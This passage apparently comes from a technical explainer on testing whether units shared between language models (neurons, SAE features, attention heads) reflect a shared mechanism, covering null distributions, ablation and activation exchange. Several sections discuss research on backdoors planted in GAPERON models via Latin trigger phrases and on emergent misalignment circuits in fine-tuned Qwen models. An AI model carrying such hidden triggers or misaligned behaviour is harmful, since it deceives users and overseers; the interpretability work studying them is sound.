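| Shared mechanism, arbitrary choice within groups | 1.6 | 0.15 |
| No shared mechanism, ten favoured neurons | 1.1 | 0.07 |

An overlap of three neurons is only about twice as likely in the first case as in the second. For sets the size of Gemma's and MedGemma's, the hypergeometric test gives a p-value of 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ in both cases. A fairer null accounts for the ten favoured neurons but not for the arbitrary choices. Under that null, an overlap of one or two neurons is no longer significant, even though a fully shared mechanism would usually produce an overlap of that size in this example.

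### Recovering overlap between groups

Four changes to the method can reduce the effect of arbitrary choices. Each also affects how much overlap arises by chance, so the researcher has to apply it when calculating both the null and the rerun overlap.

#### Selecting whole groups with an elastic net

Zou and Hastie proposed the elastic net, which adds an L2 penalty to the L1 penalty. If the weights of two identical neurons must add up to s, the L2 penalty, which is based on the sum of squared weights, is smallest when each weight is s/2. The probe therefore selects both neurons rather than just one, while the L1 penalty still removes neurons that don't improve the prediction.

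The selected neurons now come in groups, so the hypergeometric test counts one coincidence several times. Suppose each set contains eight groups of five neurons, and the sets share a single group. The two sets of 40 then have 5 neurons in common, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴ in a pool of 348,160. If all the neurons in the model came in groups of five, the pool would have 69,632 groups, and sharing one group out of eight would give a p-value of 0.0009. A label-permutation null accounts for the grouping correctly if the researcher refits the elastic net to each set of shuffled labels, with the same balance between the penalties and the same set size.

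#### Using how often each neuron is selected

A researcher can also run the L1 probe on many resamples and keep the neurons it selects most often. The BERT study kept 45 to 62 neurons per generator, out of the 91 to 146 that at least one fit had selected. *NeuronFuzz* (2026), which looks for neurons associated with harmful requests, also requires a neuron's weight to have the same sign across bootstrap runs. This removes neurons that predict harm in some samples and its absence in others.

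A frequency threshold removes unreliable neurons, but it can also remove a shared mechanism. On fresh samples, the regression would select each of the two near-duplicate neurons from the earlier example about 64% of the time. Neither would reach an 80% threshold, so both would be dropped. With bootstrap samples from a single dataset, the neuron that happened to be ahead in that dataset could pass, and the choice between them would be arbitrary again.

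Comparing the selection frequencies directly avoids the threshold. They are estimates of p_i and q_i, so they can be used in the ratio given earlier. If each run in both models picks one of two duplicates with equal probability, the ratio is 1, whereas a single run from each model would pick the same duplicate only half the time.

To build the null distribution, the researcher shuffles the labels once, runs the whole series of resamples on the shuffled data, and then repeats this with a new shuffle. The labels stay fixed within a series because, if they were reshuffled for each resample, no neuron would be selected consistently and even a weak result would look impressive by comparison. With 15 fits per series, 999 shuffles require about 15,000 fits.

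#### Clustering neurons before counting

Researchers can also sort neurons into clusters with similar activity and count how many clusters appear in both sets. The clustering should not use the labels. To compare two models, they can run both on the same text and group neurons that behave alike in both models, so that each cluster has the same members in each.

The pool is now the number of clusters, but larger clusters are more likely to be selected. A random set of a neurons includes at least one from a cluster of s neurons with a probability of about a × s/N, when this is small. A large cluster can therefore make a chance match likely. If one cluster contained 10% of all neurons, random sets of 9 and 7 neurons would both include a neuron from it 32% of the time. To account for cluster size, the random null should draw individual neurons and then look up their clusters, rather than draw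 clusters directly. A label-permutation null does this automatically if the clusters stay fixed.

#### Accepting a correlated partner

The researcher can also leave the sets as they are and loosen the definition of a match. A neuron in Gemma's set then counts as shared if MedGemma's set contains the same neuron or one that correlates with it above 0.7 on the same text. Each neuron should count in only one match, because otherwise one neuron could match several in the other set.

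If every neuron has k acceptable partners, including itself, a random match is about k times as likely, and the p-value for three matches rises by a factor of about k³. With k = 100, three matches between sets of 9 and 7 neurons have a p-value of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 4.2 × 10⁻¹³. Cavus and colleagues report whether each selected neuron has a partner above 0.7, but not how many, so this factor can't be calculated from their results. k also varies between neurons, and those with many partners are easier to match. Applying the same matching rule to sets selected with shuffled labels accounts for this.

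The hallucination study uses none of these four methods, so its overlap could be low because the probes chose different members of the same groups. Testing this would require only the activations that the probes already use.

### Unstable rankings of SAE features

Top-k rankings can be unstable without an L1 penalty. Van der Ben and colleagues tested this for SAE features ranked by how well a language model's description predicts their activity. For each feature, they based the description on ten text sequences drawn at random from the 100 that activated it most. They did this five times, and any two draws shared one sequence on average.

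For three of the four scores tested, the ten best features from two different draws overlapped about as much as random selections would, or less. The same was true of the top 20. But rewording the descriptions had left the top ten almost unchanged for one of these scores, so a researcher who checked only the wording would conclude that its ranking was stable.

"Less than chance" shouldn't be taken literally here. The experiment covered 239 features on Pythia-160M, so two randomly chosen sets of ten would share 0.42 features on average, or about four in total across all ten pairs of draws. A total of only two or three would be unremarkable.

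The draws may also have differed in more than their examples. On Pythia-160M, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. If each draw were an independent random choice for every feature, these averages should differ by only a few hundredths. The result is still a warning about rankings based on ten examples, but it may overstate how much the choice of examples matters. It also concerns how easy features are to describe, so it doesn't show that rankings by relevance to a task are equally unstable.

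#### Important features that don't recur

When units are ranked by importance, instability can be concentrated among the highest-ranked ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with different random seeds on ten language models. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions got worse when they removed it, and counted a feature as shared if another SAE had a decoder direction whose cosine similarity with the feature's own was at least 0.7.

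In GPT-2, the most important features were less likely to recur in another run than randomly chosen ones. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of a random 50. Four other models showed a similar pattern. Across whole dictionaries, however, more important features were slightly more likely to recur, so the problem mainly affects the top of the ranking, which is the part researchers use.

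Selection is unstable because a few extremely large activations put most of the variation in a model's activations along a single direction. An SAE can reproduce this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and cancel out in other directions. The TopK design limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so training does not favor either solution, and each seed produces a different combination. Removing one of these features disrupts the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which gives the feature a high importance score.

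Adding an L1 penalty on the features' activations raised the match rate of GPT-2's top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. In a probe, the penalty has the opposite effect. Features that point only partly along the main direction need larger total activations, so the penalty favours a solution with better-aligned features. It does not favour one of two duplicate neurons over the other.

Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the output. In the affected models, this raised the match rate of the top 50 features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The match rate for whole dictionaries stayed between 44% and 68%. In Gemma 2, where the dominant direction accounts for less of the variation, the top features already matched at rates of 87% and 92% without the change.

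An average over a whole dictionary therefore can't replace measuring how much the selected features overlap between reruns. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average similarity of about 0.80 between matched features of separately trained TopK SAEs, but even with a high average, few of the top 50 features may recur. Two studies that each train their own SAE on the same model could find almost no overlap between their most important features. The researcher should train a second SAE on each model, repeat the full selection procedure on it, and use the overlap between the two selections as the benchmark.

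## Whether the shared units do the same work

An overlap that is larger than a fair null predicts and recurs across reruns shows that two searches find the same units, but those units may still function differently in the two models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) describes a case in which shared neurons have opposite effects.

Researchers trained three reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that further training can favour the better ones. One model learned from judgements of helpfulness, one from judgements of harmlessness and one from both. In each of the first two, they took the 10% of neurons with the highest average activation. The two sets had a Jaccard index of about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. Sets drawn uniformly from all neurons would have given about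 0.05, so much of the overlap, but not all, comes from both sets being concentrated in the same layers.

They then copied the shared neurons' activations from each single-purpose model into the model trained on both. A task scored +1 if the two copies changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tasks, the average was −0.5 for the shared neurons and +0.375 for random ones. On helpfulness tasks, the averages were −0.04 and +0.09, which are too close to tell apart.

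*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports a milder case, in which a language model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness share about 15,000 neurons. Copying these neurons' activations from the helpfulness model into the safety model made its answers more helpful but less safe, and copying them the other way had the opposite effect. Both kinds of training rely on the same neurons but set them to different activation levels.

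### Removing only the shared units

The most direct test is to disable the shared units in each model and measure the behaviour. Disabling an equal number of random units, matched by layer and activity, shows how much damage to expect from disabling any units. Disabling an equal number of unshared units from the selected sets shows whether the shared ones matter more than the rest. Measuring performance on an unrelated task as well distinguishes a loss of the behaviour from a loss of general ability.

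Cavus and colleagues ran part of this test. They multiplied the activations of all the selected neurons by 0 or 2 while each model answered 500 questions, with five random seeds. The table gives the accuracy.

| | Suppressed (× 0) | Normal | Amplified (× 2) | Random same-layer neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma on TriviaQA, 9 neurons | 0.472 | 0.496 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma on BioASQ, 7 neurons | 0.477 | 0.486 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

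The paper concludes that the neurons have a causal effect beyond the random baseline. But its p-values, below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, come from comparing suppression of these neurons with running the model normally, not with suppressing random neurons. In Gemma, suppressing these neurons lowers accuracy by 2.4 points and suppressing random neurons lowers it by 1.4, a difference of five questions in 500. The p-values may also be too small. Accuracy varied by less than 0.01 between seeds, but it would vary by about 0.022 if each seed used new questions. The seeds therefore appear to have reused the same questions, so five answers to one question may have been counted as five independent results.

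The direction of the effect is also a problem for the idea that these neurons promote hallucination. Suppressing them should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell in both models, and it also fell when the neurons were twice as active. General damage to the models would produce this pattern. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability, and they call such a test the most important follow-up.

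These interventions don't isolate the effect of the three neurons that Gemma and MedGemma share, because each one changed a whole set of neurons at once. Cavus and colleagues propose ablating the shared neurons one at a time as a next step.

Tanwar and Atanasova compared the effect of removing shared neurons with that of removing unshared ones. Removing the shared neurons lowered the accuracy of the model trained on both objectives by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Removing the neurons found in only one set lowered it by at most 1.2 points. At a Jaccard index of 0.5, the shared group is twice as large as either unshared group, so removing equal numbers would have been fairer, but size alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

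The importance of shared neurons is also only limited evidence that they do the same work in each model. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that removing neurons that recur across GPT-2 models increases a model's prediction error much more than removing other neurons. But removing neurons that are active on most text would have this effect whatever their function.

### Shared heads in the GAPERON models

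*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* combines an overlap count with two checks on function. GAPERON is a family of language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained largely on French and English. Their developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One three-word Latin phrase makes a model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German. The researchers asked whether these triggers work through the attention heads that control the output language in ordinary text.

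They ran two searches for each language:

1. For trigger heads, the model reads an English passage followed by a fake trigger of the same length. The researchers replace one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, then record how much the log-probability of the first token of a French or German continuation rises.
2. For language heads, there is no trigger. The researchers replace one head's output on an English passage with its average output on passages in the target language, and record the same quantity.

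The comparison used the ten highest-scoring heads from each search. The Jaccard index between the trigger heads and language heads for the same language ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which corresponds to 3 to 6 shared heads. In the 8B model, the two sets share 5 heads for French and 6 for German. Under random selection, sharing 5 has a p-value below 10⁻⁶ in every model. The smallest overlap, 3 heads, is much weaker evidence, with a p-value of about 0.0006 in a pool of 512 heads.

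The searches for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, found many of the same language heads, so these heads are not a by-product of the backdoors. The researchers report no set of heads for an unrelated task, so it is unclear whether some heads rank highly in any search of this kind.

The first functional check was to remove the shared heads and measure perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. This was compared with the perplexity after removing an equal number of random heads, by subtracting the second from the first. For German, the difference ranged from about 0.2 to 50, both with and without the trigger. For French, it was noticeable only in the 1B model and close to zero in the 8B and 24B models. The random heads apparently came from any layer, while the shared ones are mostly in the upper layers, so layer position could explain part of the German result.

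The researchers attribute the contrast to the large amount of French in the training data. In the main text, they suggest that French is a default mode for these models, and in an appendix, that the models have redundant pathways for French, which compensate for the missing heads. These explanations imply different results. If French is the default, removing the heads while the model reads German should shift its predictions towards French. If the pathways are redundant, removing more French heads should eventually raise the model's perplexity on French. The researchers test neither explanation, and neither explanation alone accounts for why the 1B model does depend on the shared heads.

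The second check takes the top shared head in each model and computes the cosine between its average output after a trigger and its average output in ordinary text. Within a language, the cosine was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. Between French and German it was closer to zero, which rules out that the head adds the same vector to any text. But the agreement within a language is only partial. For French in the 8B model, where the cosine was 0.37, only 14% of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

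The trigger seems to work through existing language heads for German. In the larger models, the heads also overlap for French, but the models barely depend on the shared ones. Even for German, the overlap covers only the later part of the process. Patching whole layers showed that the model forms information about the trigger in the first 7.5% to 25% of its depth, before most of the shared heads.

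### Exchanging activations between models

If shared units do the same work, one model's activations should be able to replace the other's. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tried this with three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Each had been trained on harmful advice in one area (medicine, finance or extreme sports) and gave harmful answers in other areas too, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

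Each of 368 heads was scored by how far it moved the original model's activations towards a direction associated with misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Under random selection, the probability of at least this much overlap (the p-value) is about 10⁻¹¹. However, all three searches used the same prompts and example answers, which may favour the same heads.

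Replacing the outputs of each version's top five heads with the original model's outputs reduced the rate of misaligned answers:

| Trained on | Unchanged | Top five replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The last column is the average over ten random sets matched by layer, none of which lowered the rate as much as the selected heads did. This test covers all five heads, not just the three shared ones.

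For the exchange itself, Haseeb and Tahir used only the shared heads. Let S be a model's preference for a fixed misaligned answer over an aligned one. They calculated

recovery = (S with the donor's heads − S with the original heads) / (S with its own heads − S with the original heads).

A recovery of 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect as the model's own, and 0 means they do no more than the original model's heads. Average recovery for the six pairs of donor and recipient ranged from 0.59 to 1.19. Recovery on individual prompts ranged from 0.02 to 2.73, and there were only nine prompts. Haseeb and Tahir didn't exchange any unshared or random heads for comparison, so the result doesn't show that the shared heads are especially interchangeable, as many parts of the three models might be interchangeable because of their common origin.

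In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) looked for neurons in Llama 3 models that take part in arithmetic whether the problem is written in symbols, words or code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. As controls, they copied activations from a problem with different numbers, or copied the activations of random neurons. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the same problem corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction.

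Even so, the copied activations come from the last token in the later layers, where a linear probe can already decode the answer. Copying them may therefore just transfer an answer the model has already computed, which would not show that the shared neurons compute it in both formats.

### Comparing the effects of matched features

To test whether matched features from separately trained SAEs do the same work, a researcher can remove each one separately and compare the changes in the output. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. Let δ_A be the change from removing a feature and δ_B the change from removing its match in an SAE trained with another seed. With sums over the same images, the error is

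ε = Σ‖δ_B − δ_A‖² / Σ‖δ_A‖².

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25. If the two changes have cosine c and the second is r times as long as the first, ε equals 1 + r² − 2rc. For a given c, the lowest possible ε is 1 − c², so a pair can pass only if c is at least 0.87.

As a control, Li paired each feature with another feature's match. In the table, a match is strong if its encoder and decoder cosines both exceed 0.7. The last column comes from a larger sample of 2,560 matched pairs per setting.

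| Setting | Matched pairs that pass | Permuted pairs that pass | Strong matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 54 of 512 | 0 of 1,536 | 304 of 512 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 230 of 512 | 0 of 1,536 | 1,057 of 1,338 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 356 of 512 | 0 of 1,536 | 1,790 of 2,016 |

None of the 4,608 permuted pairs passed, but this is a weak control because two unrelated changes have a cosine near zero, which makes ε at least about 1. Pairing each feature with its second-closest candidate would be a harder test.

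The last column matters more for overlap counts. No weak match passed in any of these settings, but 11% to 41% of the strong matches failed. Two features can point the same way but be active on different parts of an image, so a count of features with similar directions can include many with different effects.

Li also found a check that takes less compute. It compares what the two features add at the layer where the SAE operates, and it predicted the outcome correctly for about 99% of pairs. One of its errors persisted on new images. In that case, the two features added nearly the same vectors, but the later layers made the small difference large.

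In language models, the comparison requires testing both units on the same large set of prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual features of Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few features changed the scores in a consistent direction. The effects of features involved in copying or rule-following varied most, which makes sense if the effect depends on the word being copied. Two identical features of this kind could look different if they were tested on different prompts.

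### Shared function without shared units

The hallucination probes show that overlap can be a weak guide to function. Cavus and colleagues tested transfer between three pairs of datasets on Gemma, including the NQ-Open and BioASQ pair described earlier. The table gives the AUROC in each direction.

| Datasets | Shared neurons | First probe on second dataset | Second probe on first dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
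| TriviaQA and BioASQ | 4 | 0.868 | 0.626 |
| TriviaQA and NQ-Open | 1 | 0.721 | 0.684 |
| NQ-Open and BioASQ | 0 | 0.809 | 0.646 |

The pair with no shared neurons transfers about as well as the pair with four, averaging 0.73 against 0.75. The two probes may have selected different members of the same correlated groups.

The target dataset seems to matter more than the overlap. The two highest values are for BioASQ, where Gemma's own probe reaches 0.969, so hallucinations there may be easy to detect from many sets of neurons. Training a probe on NQ-Open with four random neurons and applying it to BioASQ would show how much of the 0.809 depends on the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues don't report this baseline, or any transfer between Gemma and MedGemma. A probe that transfers shows that the neurons carry information about hallucination, but it doesn't show that the model uses that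 information.

The equivalent test for circuits runs one task with only the other task's circuit active. It measures cross-task faithfulness, the proportion of the model's performance that remains. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital city with one for naming the category of a word, and found a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital-city task, but the capital-city circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The circuits for another pair of tasks had a similar overlap, 0.64, but high faithfulness in both directions.

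Two tasks can use the same components but connect them differently. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that tasks in Gemma 3 12B shared more components than connections at every cutoff. Chance would produce some of this gap, since a model has far fewer components than connections.

High faithfulness can also mislead. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that a borrowed circuit may score well because it leaves out components that work against the task. Low overlap doesn't imply different functions either, since one task can have several dissimilar circuits, which *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls "strong circuit non-uniqueness".

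### Reading overlap and function together

| Overlap beyond a fair null | Functional result | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Removing the shared units harms the behaviour in both models more than removing matched random or unshared units, and exchanged activations have similar effects. | The models share at least part of a mechanism. Other units may also belong to it. |
| Yes | The shared units matter in both models, but exchanged activations push the behaviour in opposite directions. | The models use the same units differently, as the reward models do on harmlessness tasks. |
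| Yes | Removing the shared units has little effect in one or both models. | The units may only accompany the behaviour, or other units may compensate, as the GAPERON researchers suggest for French. |
| No | A probe or circuit from one condition works in the other. | The conditions share information or function through different units. |
| No | Nothing transfers, although the same tests work within each condition. | The mechanisms may be separate, provided the sets are large and stable enough to have shown an overlap. |

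No test has isolated the three neurons that Gemma and MedGemma share, so their overlap can't yet be placed in any row. Three neurons form only seven possible groups, so a researcher could remove each group in turn in both models. Because the models have the same architecture, the researcher could also swap the neurons' activations between them while both process the same text. The main difficulty is the number of questions needed. If 10% of answers differ between removing the shared neurons and removing random ones, detecting a one-point difference in accuracy with 80% probability takes about 7,800 questions rather than 500.
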